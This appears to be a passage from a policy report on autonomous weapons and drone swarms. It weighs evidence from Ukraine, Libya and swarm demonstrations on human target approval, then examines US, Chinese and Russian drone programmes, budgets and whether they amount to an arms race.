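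Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's recently dismissed defence minister, said in July 2026 that a drone which chooses targets with no radio link to a pilot had made test strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea. It was not yet in mass production (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports a Ukrainian manufacturer's claim that, in a 2024 test, ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. The account depends on the manufacturer's word. President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

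### What the UN panel found in Libya

Many accounts date the first autonomous attack on people to Libya in 2020, well before any of these cases. Their source is a short passage in the March 2021 report of the UN Security Council's Panel of Experts on Libya, which was monitoring an arms embargo. The panel wrote that armed drones, or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating forces and their supply convoys. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data connection to the operator, which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability.

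The panel established that the Kargu-2 had reached Libya in breach of the embargo, but not that one had chosen and attacked a person by itself. The passage groups the Kargu-2 with remotely piloted aircraft, describes what the weapon's programming allowed rather than what it did in a particular attack, and identifies nobody it killed. The phrase "remotely engaged" could even suggest that an operator was involved. The manufacturer says an operator has to choose the target. Only evidence such as the drone's software or flight records could settle that dispute, and the panel published no analysis of either.

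The Libyan case is therefore much weaker than the one in Zaporizhzhia, where investigators had the computer. The Libyan evidence shows that a weapon with a claimed autonomous mode was on a battlefield in 2020, but not that anyone used the mode.

### Seconds to approve a shot

Speed is the oldest reason for letting a machine choose targets. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers a kilometre in about three and a half seconds, so navies let guns like the Phalanx choose among incoming missiles under human supervision.

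Ukraine has a slower version of the problem. It used machine guns, electronic warfare and missiles against Russia's long-range Shahed drones, and in August 2025 it also began deploying interceptor drones, according to a New York Times report that Low (2026) reposted in *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier*. One new model, the P1-SUN Long, can detect a target by itself up to 800 metres away. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils long-range AI interceptor drone, NYT reports* (2026) reports that an operator then confirms the target before the drone locks on, follows it and destroys it.

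The faster the two aircraft approach each other, the less time the operator has. At an illustrative closing speed of 100 metres a second, 800 metres leaves eight seconds. At 200 metres a second it leaves four. An operator can confirm one target in eight seconds, but probably not ten that arrive together. Faster, jet-powered attack drones make this harder. The interceptor's designers have so far kept the human confirmation, but interception is a likely place for an army to drop it, because shooting down the wrong drone usually destroys a machine without killing anyone.

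Speed is a weaker reason to let machines attack people on the ground. A drone's operator usually has more than four seconds to decide whether to attack a soldier in a trench, but may not when a vehicle briefly breaks cover. Speed therefore mainly justifies supervised autonomy in air defence. Fedorov expects this to change as armies move towards "autonomous drones fighting autonomous drones". If he is right, machines would mostly target other machines.

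### One pilot for each drone

A remotely piloted drone needs a trained person for its whole flight, and Kramer notes that pilots have become prime targets for both sides. Russia's elite drone unit, Rubicon, also attacks the antennas and satellite terminals that Ukrainian crews depend on, according to Bondar. She reports that Russia expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030, including those in civilian work. Russian volunteer groups typically train operators for two or three months.

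Software reduces this shortage first by making the operator's job easier. Operators reportedly need only 30 minutes of training to use Ukraine's AI-guided drones. They still choose the target but no longer need the skill to steer a fast aircraft into it through a failing video link.

Cutting the number of operators is harder. Suppose a flight takes 20 minutes and the pilot steers throughout. If the drone could fly itself and needed a person for only one minute, to check its camera view and approve a target, that person could handle 20 drones in the time one used to take. That would save most of the labour, and a human would still choose every target.

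Some developers want more autonomy than this. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told The Kyiv Independent that full autonomy could multiply Ukraine's small attack drones "by a factor of 100". In the example, one person approving targets for 100 drones would have 12 seconds for each. Approval at that pace would be close to a formality, and an army might reasonably question whether to keep it. Coordination among the drones could reduce the number of separate decisions, but it would also change what the person is approving.

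One person can approve targets for 20 drones only if the link to each drone works when it needs approval. Jamming breaks those links, so an army that is both short of pilots and heavily jammed has a much stronger reason to let drones choose their own targets than an army with only one of these problems.

### Cables, decoys and mistakes

Armies can also beat jamming without autonomy. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies, which carries the video and steering commands that would otherwise go by radio, so the pilot keeps control until impact. Bohdan, a Ukrainian drone pilot, told Euromaidan Press that he expected these drones to become more common. He said the AI targeting his unit had tested was "still raw, unfinished tech" that handled moving vehicles badly.

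Bondar points out that a fibre-optic cable adds weight and reduces the drone's payload and endurance, whereas the Molniya's software resists jamming about as well without these drawbacks. A cable also does not ease the pilot shortage, and it cannot reach a city hundreds of kilometres away. Fibre optics therefore weaken the jamming argument for autonomy near the front but hardly affect it for long-range strikes. A long-range drone can still fly to coordinates that a human chose, but this works only against stationary targets.

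Poor recognition also limits what armies can leave to a machine. The V2U's software reportedly picks out vehicles, infrastructure and people by contrast, shape and motion. A plywood or inflatable decoy can imitate some of these features. Decoys fool human pilots too, but a pilot who notices that a "tank" casts the wrong shadow can turn away and warn the others. Drones running the same software may all make the same mistake.

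Friendly fire is a related problem, because both armies use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, and a machine that recognises a vehicle's type cannot tell from that which side it belongs to. The instructions in the reported Bakhmut test, to destroy everything, make military sense only where an army has none of its own people. Ukraine's front has an unusual amount of such ground. Analysts describe a "kill zone" where either side's drones can kill anyone who moves, and Kramer reports that it is wider than the 18-mile range of standard artillery shells. A crude autonomous weapon is more usable there than in a war where the two sides are mixed together, although even the kill zone may contain civilians, wounded soldiers and soldiers trying to surrender.

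Remote control has also been extremely effective. Fedorov, a committed advocate of drone warfare, says that drones cause about 95% of Russian casualties along the front. His figure covers drones of every kind, so it doesn't show how many of those casualties involved autonomy. An unsigned article, *Ukranian Drones*, reports that drones under full human control are far more abundant than semi-autonomous ones and cause most battlefield wounds. The Molniya suggests that the balance is shifting towards software that finishes an attack, though a human still chooses the target.

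### How much distrust has to explain

Distrust between great powers is hardly needed to explain why Russia and Ukraine adopted guidance software and automated interceptors. A unit that loses most of its drones to jamming will want software that can fly them the last kilometre, whatever it believes about rivals' future weapons. The same pressures give some reason to go further and let the machine choose the target, especially in long-range attacks where no link to an operator survives. Russia appears to have done this with the V2U drone, and there is no sign that its main reason was fear that a rival would do it first.

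The United States and China are not fighting each other, so they have to prepare for a battlefield they only expect, and they expect it largely because they distrust each other. The fighting in Ukraine gives them evidence of what works. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge that smaller wars are likely to speed up military AI competition by demonstrating new capabilities and spreading them. Fedorov's case for autonomous weapons has moved from battlefield need to deterrence. In an interview that razomua.media describes, he called them "the new nuclear weapons" and said that countries which have them will be protected. That argument gives a government a reason to keep building them after the war ends, but only if it doubts its neighbours' restraint.

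The war suggests that the advantage of removing the human depends on the task, and so does how much trust could achieve. Near the front, where a radio link often survives or a cable can replace it, most of the measured gain from automation comes with a human still choosing the target. Two states that trusted each other would therefore give up little by keeping the human there. They would give up much more in deep strikes against moving targets and in air defence against many fast weapons at once.

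## How drone swarms work and where a human can still decide

Armies hope to use swarms for deep strikes on moving targets and for defence against many weapons at once, the tasks where keeping a human in the decision is the greatest disadvantage. Software can divide the work among the drones while a person chooses the targets, so a swarm can coordinate itself without deciding what to attack.

### Light shows, fleets and swarms

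At the 2018 Winter Olympics, the chipmaker Intel flew 1,218 drones in a light show. The drones made no decisions because an external computer commanded each one, according to *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute. In other shows, each drone follows a preprogrammed flight path. The drones look coordinated, but they may have no information about each other.

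A single controller can also direct many drones in flight. It collects their reports and sends each drone instructions, so the group can respond to surprises, but the drones do not coordinate with each other directly. An enemy who destroys the controller can cripple the group unless another drone is ready to take over.

In a true swarm, the drones share information and divide the tasks among themselves. Each drone runs its own copy of the software, and a human can send one command to the whole group instead of instructing each drone. This coordination, rather than the number of drones, makes the group a swarm. Experts whom Ekelhof and Persi Paoli consulted or cite disagree on the minimum number, with some accepting two units and others wanting at least 40. Because the coordination happens in software, a video of drones in formation rarely shows whether they are a swarm.

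### Dividing work by auction

Swarms can divide tasks by holding an auction. Suppose a farmer sends drones A, B and C to survey an orchard, a pond and a meadow. Each drone bids the number of minutes it needs to reach an area, and the lowest bid wins. The orchard is the nearest area for both A and B, so A bids 2 for it and B bids 3. C bids 3 for the meadow. Each drone keeps a table of the best bid so far for each area and sends any changes to the others. When A's bid reaches B, B's software records A as the winner and bids 4 for the pond. Neither of the others can get there sooner, so the tables match and the auction ends.

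Then C's battery fails. A and B stop receiving its messages, and after a set time their software auctions the meadow again. A would need 7 minutes to fly there from the orchard and B would need 5 from the pond, so B adds the meadow to the end of its route. The farmer has done nothing since the launch, yet the drones still survey only the areas on the farmer's list.

Drones may also have to reassign work when a new task turns up during the mission, as Aziz, Pal and colleagues point out in *Task Allocation using a Team of Robots* (2022). When the drones are armed, it matters a great deal who can add tasks, because if the drones can add whatever their cameras find and then attack it, the software is choosing targets as well as dividing them up.

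Auctions do not always find the best plan, because an early winner can take an area that would have been better assigned to another drone. One standard method guarantees a conflict-free plan at least half as good as the best possible one, according to *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026).

Coordination also suffers when messages go missing. If C had only lost its radio, both B and C would have surveyed the meadow. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) simulated four robots that had to visit ten locations, using six methods of dividing the work. The study tested 500 layouts, each with perfect communication and with 24 kinds of interference. When reports of finished tasks got lost, several robots could visit the same place. In a separate test, the robots had to agree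 on a complete plan before moving. Two methods produced stable plans under every condition, but three others, including an auction method, became unreliable as communication got worse.

Jamming is a reason to build swarms, but it can also disrupt the radio links that drones use to coordinate. An attacking swarm might then waste a weapon on a target that another drone has already destroyed, or leave a target untouched. Drones can coordinate without radio by watching their neighbours, as fish do, but Ekelhof and Persi Paoli warn that the behaviour of such a group is very hard to predict.

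### Why numbers strain human approval

Suppose a swarm finds 200 targets a minute and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one. Keeping up would take 100 people working constantly. In practice, an army would need more, because targets come in bursts and people need rest. If it had only ten people, they would have three seconds to check each target.

The workload depends on the number of targets, not the number of drones. Twenty drones sent against one missile launcher need only one approval. One-way attack drones also limit the number of approvals, since each can attack only once. Two hundred of them, each with a separate target, would require 200 approvals. At 30 seconds each, one person would need 100 minutes, which is longer than many small drones can fly, but ten people could do it in ten minutes.

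Staff can also do much of the checking before launch. If the targets are fuel tanks at an air base, staff can select every tank from satellite images the day before, and the swarm needs no approvals in flight. The strain on staff is worst when the targets move or when nobody knows where the targets are until the swarm finds them.

### Approving more than one target at a time

An army with too few people to check every target while the drones are in flight can have them approve something broader than individual targets. In some of these arrangements a human still chooses the target, while in others the software does.

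| What the human does | What the software chooses | Type of weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each target | Which drone attacks, and how | Semi-autonomous |
| Approves a group of identified targets | Which drone attacks which target, and in what order | Semi-autonomous, if the software cannot add targets |
| Approves an area, a time limit and a type of target | The individual targets | Fully autonomous, unless a human watches and can stop it |
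| Only holds a veto | The individual targets | Supervised autonomy, while the veto works |

CODE, a programme run by the US military's research agency DARPA, used an arrangement close to individual approval. Its drones recommended actions, and a supervisor could approve them, reject them or send the drones to collect more information. CODE's manager compared the group to a wolf pack or a basketball team working from a shared plan, and did not consider it a swarm.

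Approving targets as a group can save a lot of time and still leave the choice of targets to a person. An operator who sees twelve armoured vehicles in a column can mark all twelve at once and let the drones divide them up. But the approval has to cover those twelve vehicles and no others. If it covers "the column" and a bus pulls in behind, the software may decide whether the bus is part of it. The same problem arises when a formation scatters before the drones arrive.

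Approving an area is a much bigger step. A commander might let a swarm attack any air-defence radar inside a marked zone for the next hour. Limits like these can protect civilians, particularly if the zone is empty desert or open sea. They are also familiar to armed forces, as Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note that fighter pilots already search for targets inside an assigned "box". But a pilot can decide whether a particular object is a target, whereas a swarm's software selects each radar within the commander's limits. If nobody can intervene after launch, the swarm is fully autonomous, even if the zone is small.

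A human who only has to veto a swarm's attacks may still have too little time to judge each one. One supervisor watching 200 attacks a minute has 0.3 seconds for each. The supervisor could halt the whole swarm if something went obviously wrong, but would probably miss a single mistaken target. A veto also requires a working communication link. With one Ukrainian system, the operator may be able to transmit to the drones only once a minute, so if the drones could find and hit a target between two transmissions, the operator could not stop them.

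The same swarm can therefore change category in flight. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* (Klare, 2019) describes drones with orders to fire at their own discretion if they lose contact with their controllers. Such drones could need human approval for every target until the link fails, then become fully autonomous. An army can prevent this by programming the drones to return home when they lose contact, or to attack only targets that a human has already approved.

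### What armies have demonstrated

The best-known demonstrations and reported uses in combat differ greatly in size, and in how much is known about what the humans did.

| Event | Number of drones | Task | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perdix, United States, October 2016 | 103 | Fly in formation | Operators chose from set manoeuvres |
| Israel in Gaza, May 2021 | Not disclosed | Find and help attack Hamas fighters | Not clear from public accounts |
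| DARPA's OFFSET, November 2021 | 81–93 real air and ground robots in the main sessions, plus simulated ones | Search a mock town and disable mock enemies | One commander assigned tasks |
| Ukraine, 2025 | Reportedly about three to eight | Attack Russian positions | Operators defined targets and authorised strikes |
| China, broadcast in January 2026 | More than 200 | Launch and fly together | One soldier controlled the swarm, according to state television |
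| China's Swarm-2 truck system, 2026 | Up to 96 | Launch from trucks and complete a mission together | One person controls the swarm, according to its maker |

Perdix is a surveillance drone that weighs 290 grams. Three fighter jets released 103 of them over California, and the Department of Defense said they had shown collective decision-making and "self-healing". Video of the test shows them flying in a line, a horseshoe and a circle, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Office Launches Swarm Of 103 Micro UAVs*. The Strategic Capabilities Office's *Perdix Fact Sheet* compares the operator to a sports coach who calls a "play", such as surveying a field, and leaves the drones to work out how to run it. The drones cannot change the play, which makes them easier to predict. If the drones were armed, an operator who ordered them to "destroy these three trucks" would still be choosing the targets,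 but one who ordered them to "destroy any trucks in that field" would be leaving that choice to the drones.

DARPA's OFFSET program produced much better evidence because researchers measured how the human operator coped. Its final exercise, at an army training site in Tennessee, involved more than 300 air and ground robots from two teams, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021). C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reports that one operator controlled 130 physical drones and 30 simulated ones.

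*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied the commanders of one of the teams. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and gave orders such as "surveil this building", and a central computer could pick suitable robots. The system was therefore partly a fleet under one controller, although for some tasks the robots had to avoid each other on their own. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and speech, and an algorithm used these to estimate workload every five seconds. Only 3.2% of 12,181 estimates reached overload. The share rose to 16% during a visit by officials, on a day when the team launched as many robots as it could.

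Adams and colleagues answer their title's question with "Yes!", which is fair for supervision, with some reservations. Both commanders had helped develop the system, and other team members changed batteries and watched for accidents. The workload estimates also relied partly on a model because the researchers could not track the commanders' eyes inside the headset.

The exercise hardly tested target selection, which is its biggest limitation as evidence about weapons. Printed tags, similar to QR codes, marked which objects represented enemies and which represented civilians. A robot read the tag, looked it up in a table and responded. The study therefore shows that one trained person can send about a hundred robots around a town, but not that one person could judge a hundred possible targets.

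China claims larger numbers, but with much weaker evidence. On 20 January 2026, state television showed a test by the Chinese military's National University of Defence Technology. The military said that one soldier could control more than 200 drones, according to Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026). DroneXL (2026), which called the test a technical milestone, reported that the footage showed fixed-wing drones taking off from several vehicles at once. The footage doesn't show what the soldier decided. If each of 200 drones had its own target and the soldier spent 30 seconds on each, approving them all would take the hour and forty minutes calculated above. A soldier directing an attack by that many drones would almost certainly have to approve targets in groups, select them beforehand or leave the choice to software.

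The China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned defence company, makes the Swarm-2 system. Each truck carries 48 drones, and a command vehicle can reportedly manage 96, according to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*. In a state television video, the company's engineers said the drones could finish a mission together "even with zero signal" and operate "entirely on their own without human controls". According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026), similar claims from China's civilian drone industry lend this some credibility. Even if the engineers' claim is true, it may refer only to flying and coordination. A swarm that loses its signal after a human has chosen the targets can complete the mission alone and still be semi-autonomous.

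Israel's operation in Gaza is often called the first use of a drone swarm in combat. Public accounts don't make clear whether the drones divided tasks among themselves or how much their operators decided, so the operation is poor evidence of autonomy. Ukraine's use of swarms is better documented. Software from the company Swarmer lets drones adjust to each other's movements and keep their distance from one another, while operators plan the mission, define targets and authorise strikes.

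Swarms that attack targets have been far smaller than swarms that only fly. In a December 2020 test of Golden Horde, a US programme for cooperating munitions, the two weapons tested hit the wrong target, according to *Drone swarms* (Verbruggen, 2021). In a more recent live-fire test in Florida, one operator commanded three drones that destroyed three targets, according to a company account in Defense and Munitions. Shield AI planned to demonstrate at least ten of the US military's new LUCAS attack drones in the second half of 2026, SOFX (2026) reported. Shield AI advertises software that can act "without human intervention" but also says that a human operator keeps command authority. Both statements can be true if the software controls the flight and the operator controls the attack.

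### Does swarming lead to full autonomy?

Klare expects the human role to keep shrinking. He argues that armed forces want large groups of cheap machines, that these machines act quickly, and that rivals in a hurry may give them more authority before anyone understands their limits. The limit on how fast people can approve targets supports part of this argument, since a handful of people could not check 200 new targets a minute.

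Drones can coordinate without software choosing their targets. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a swarm in which a human picks the target and authorises the attack, while the drones decide which of them should carry it out, based on their distance and payload. They conclude that losing human control is "not an inevitable consequence" of swarming. A swarm could make human control easier if some of its drones relayed messages around a jammer or showed the operator a target from several angles.

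*Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) predicted that humans would assign missions to a swarm instead of piloting each vehicle. This is probably right, but it leaves open the main question of whether a human chooses the targets. "Destroy these six launchers" and "destroy any launchers you find" are both missions, but a human has chosen the targets only in the first.

As with single drones, the broader order helps an army little against fixed targets such as bridges but a lot against mobile missile launchers hidden over a wide area.

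An American planner watching the Chinese engineers' video cannot tell which kind of order their drones would receive, and so has good reason to prepare for the worst.

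## What the United States, China and Russia are building, and whether they are racing

Planners who fear the worst have to ask for money, place orders and set up new units, and outsiders can follow much of this. The American records are by far the most complete. China publishes little about its military budget beyond the total, and Russia keeps much of its budget secret. Outsiders learn what those two countries are building mostly from speeches, parades, scattered contracts and captured drones.

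### Replicator's promise and delivery

In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. It wanted them to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose, and to work in the air, on land and at sea, either alone or in swarms, according to a speaker at an event that Brookings (2025) held two years later. The Pentagon created the programme in the hope of countering China's mass in a possible Pacific war, WTMA (2025) reported. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, wanted to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people rather than match a Chinese drone fleet.

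By the deadline, the armed forces had received hundreds of systems, according to current and former officials cited by DefenseScoop (2025). The Washington Times (2025) noted that the exact number is classified. Officials defending the programme told MeriTalk that the Pentagon had thousands more on contract.

Responsible Statecraft, drawing on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, gives several reasons for the shortfall. Some systems were unreliable, and others were too expensive or too slow to make in quantity. A few were unfinished, or existed only as a concept, when the Pentagon selected them. The Pentagon also struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones and attack with them. The software problem matters most for autonomy, because without such software, buying more drones only increases their number. Replicator did not have working software on time, even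 though it had political backing and a clear rival.

### The $53.6 billion request

The Pentagon then moved Replicator to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new body inside Special Operations Command. DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026, the budget year that ended in September 2026. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), this appears to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

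The increase is much smaller than it looks, because much of this spending was previously in other accounts. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request groups "all unmanned efforts" together for the first time, including procurement, training and maintenance.

DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) allows a fairer comparison. The Pentagon asked for $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and logistics, plus $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. A year earlier it had asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov describes the new total as triple fiscal 2026 spending, which implies a higher starting point of about $25 billion.

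| What is compared | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWG's own budget | $0.23 billion | $54.6 billion | About 240 times |
| Requests for drones and counter-drone weapons | $16.5 billion | $74.6 billion | 4.5 times |
| The same, against fiscal 2026 spending | About $25 billion | $74 billion | 3 times |
| Drones without counter-drone weapons or logistics | $13.4 billion | At least $25.7 billion | At least 1.9 times |

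The last row is a minimum because the separate $21 billion also covers some autonomous aircraft. Even so, the request would roughly double American spending on drones in one year, and might quadruple it.

### Money that Congress has not provided

Only $1 billion of the money requested for DAWG was in the regular budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Jules Hurst, the acting Pentagon comptroller, said officials had put that money there partly because reconciliation funding is more flexible and partly because they wanted a one-time boost.

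The gamble has gone badly so far. *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (Santaliz, 2026) reports that House Republicans called the $350 billion reconciliation package dead on arrival unless it came with spending cuts. They had 16 days left in session, and Democrats take control in January 2027. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said reconciliation was still an option but that he also wanted to explore working with Democrats on the funding.

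In the regular defence budget, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* allots only $6.2 billion to drones and counter-drone systems. That is about a twelfth of the request, though the comparison is rough because the bill may fund some of the individual services' drones under other headings. The $6.2 billion includes an extra $3 billion for DAWG, which would be 13 times its previous budget.

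In October 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon was seeking roughly $50 billion in reconciliation funding for autonomous and robotic systems. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, treats this as separate from the $53.6 billion, but notes that it is unclear from the budget documents whether the two overlap. They probably do, because the $53.6 billion was also supposed to come through reconciliation, so adding the two figures to get more than $100 billion probably counts the same money twice.

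The Pentagon might still buy the drones even if it loses the vote. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, suggested in June that the department could give up some of its most advanced conventional weapons to pay for them (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Hegseth told the October audience to expect hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year and millions in later years. Given Replicator's record, these numbers are better read as ambitions than as forecasts.

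### A command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a four-star officer will lead it, and it will have some of the powers of a separate military service. Each military department is also creating career paths for autonomy specialists.

An internal Pentagon memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the start date for the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans to send its choice of commander to the president by 7 January. A command of this type needs legislation, but the memo's two signatories wrote that the defense secretary could delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

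The command's approved mission is to build and sustain affordable unmanned forces quickly while "winning the cost exchange", which means making a drone cost more for an enemy to stop than for the United States to build. The mission does not determine who approves an attack. But the command will have a budget, a general and people whose careers depend on autonomy, so it will have its own reasons to ask for more autonomy, whatever China does.

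### How much of the money buys autonomy

"Autonomous systems" is a loose label in American budgets. The $53.6 billion breaks down as follows, according to Oliverio:

| Category | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | $16.9 billion | 32% |
| Counter-drone systems | $14.4 billion | 27% |
| Contested logistics (supplying forces under attack) | $13.5 billion | 25% |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | 8% |
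| Institutional systems and personnel | $4.3 billion | 8% |

Only a twelfth of the money, $4.5 billion, goes to something labelled autonomy, and "collaborative autonomy" suggests software that helps drones work together. Drones can divide up targets that a human has chosen, so even this money might not buy a single fully autonomous weapon. Some of the $16.9 billion for unmanned systems presumably pays for onboard software too, but an outsider can't tell from the categories whether a human has to approve attacks by drones that use it.

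Spending on autonomy is also a poor guide to how much of it an army gets, because copying finished software to another thousand drones costs very little. The large sums in drone budgets go to airframes, warheads, factories and crews.

### China: a doctrine, a parade and few figures

Chinese military writers describe modernisation in three stages. Armies first mechanise, then connect their forces through information networks, and finally become "intelligentized", with AI taking over part of the sensing, planning and fighting. China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress in 2022 that China should speed up development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

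Neither statement commits China to removing human approval. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) notes that some Chinese scholars have gone further and speculated about a battlefield "singularity", when combat moves too fast for human decisions. Their speculation isn't policy, and American writers have described much the same future, which they call "hyperwar".

In the white paper, Chinese officials also accused the United States of provoking competition among major countries and sharply raising its defence spending. They warned of a widening technological gap and admitted that China's forces lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. Chinese officials were worried about American technology, and the Pentagon launched Replicator because it feared China's numerical advantage. Both governments thought they were catching up, which can easily keep a security dilemma going.

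Chinese procurement is much harder to measure. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used published contracts from 2020 to estimate that China's military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems. That figure is old and excludes secret contracts. China publishes no figure comparable to the Pentagon's $53.6 billion, so nobody outside China can say confidently which country spends more on military drones.

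China displayed many kinds of unmanned weapons at its military parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, including drones designed to fly with crewed fighters, large uncrewed submarines and four-legged robots. Observers cannot tell from a parade whether the vehicles are real or convincing models, how many work, or what their software does when the radio link fails. Displays of Chinese drone swarms have the same limits.

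China's clearest advantage is its industry. The country supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, according to research cited by Kempkey and colleagues, and its civilian companies dominate the world market for small drones. Kempkey and colleagues also cite a 2026 RAND assessment that cheaper and more capable unmanned systems may favour "affordable mass" and the industrial powers that can produce it. If so, China could expand its drone forces quickly in a crisis without a large peacetime budget that other countries would notice.

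### Russia: robots promised, cheap drones delivered

In the mid-2010s, Russia's Military-Industrial Commission set the boldest public target of the three countries, which was to make 30% of Russia's military equipment robotic by 2025. There is no public sign that Russia came close. One of its best-known robots, an armoured vehicle called the Uran-9, repeatedly lost contact with its operators during trials in Syria in 2018.

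Russia built large numbers of small drones instead. President Vladimir Putin said in September 2024 that annual production would rise tenfold, to nearly 1.4 million. That figure is an official claim, and most of those drones needed a pilot. Russia's progress in autonomy came largely from weapons that were not in the old plans, such as the Molniya and the V2U.

Russian Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced a separate branch for unmanned systems in December 2024, and a senior officer said in November 2025 that Russia had formed it. Russia was following Ukraine, its enemy in the war, which had created its own drone branch in 2024. The United States is further behind and plans to have a command in 2027.

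Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but added that nobody should have a monopoly. People often quote his remark as evidence of a race. But Russia's drone industry depends too heavily on foreign help to be much of an independent competitor. It uses Chinese electronics and Iranian designs, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to one Russian drone factory, according to Kempkey and colleagues. In drones, China and Russia behave more like partners than competitors, although both are rivals of the United States.

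### Scharre's objection

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in 2021 that there was no AI arms race. He took his definition from a 1979 article by the political scientist Michael Wallace. On that definition, an arms race requires:

- two or more countries whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time;
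- growth that comes from their military competition and not from domestic causes;
- foreign and defence policies that depend heavily on each other;
- roughly comparable capabilities.

Wallace put normal growth at 4–5% a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10% and may reach 20–25%.

Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the last two conditions, but he thought the claim of a race failed on spending. The best estimate he had was that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of its budget.

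He also argued that AI is a general technology, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a weapon. Countries may compete to adopt it across their economies, and the winners may become stronger militarily, but most of the investment is private and unrelated to arms.

Scharre thought the United States and China were in a security dilemma that could end badly even without a surge in spending. One danger was that each side would automate more decisions to match the other's speed, until commanders lost control of the fighting. High-speed trading has created a similar problem on stock exchanges, where it has contributed to sudden crashes. A regulator can force all traders to pause, but nobody can force two opposing armies to do the same.

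The other danger was that governments would test too little. The V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, shows how this can happen even when no enemy is close to catching up. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people.

Scharre added that slow bureaucracy does not prevent haste, because a programme can take decades and still rush the most important stage. Replicator fits this description quite well, since it missed its target and the Pentagon had also selected unfinished systems.

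### The spending test on recent figures

Scharre's figures are six years old. The American defence request for fiscal 2027 is $1.5 trillion, 42% larger than the previous year's budget, according to Bloomberg Government. If Congress approved the full request and the Pentagon spent it within the year, the United States would far exceed Wallace's threshold.

Much of that growth depends on the stalled reconciliation bill. A 42% increase implies a budget of about $1.06 trillion the year before. Without the bill's $350 billion, the request falls to $1.15 trillion, an increase of about 9% before adjusting for inflation. That is faster than Wallace's normal rate but slower than his arms races. Pentagon officials gave a higher figure, 22.6%, for growth in general defence funding, probably because they left the previous year's one-off money out of the comparison. On their figure, the United States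 would still pass the test.

Wallace was also interested in what governments actually spend. Money approved in one year can take several years to use. Congress passed an earlier reconciliation bill in the summer of 2025, but almost a year later the Pentagon had committed only half of its share of the money, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The committee put its own bill at 3.22% of GDP, well below the Cold War average.

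China's spending shows no comparable jump. Its official defence budget grew by 7.2% in 2025, as it did in each of the previous two years. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which also counts spending outside that budget, put real growth at 7% in 2024. This is somewhat above Wallace's normal range, but slower than the double-digit increases China announced in most years of the 2000s, long before autonomous weapons were a widespread concern.

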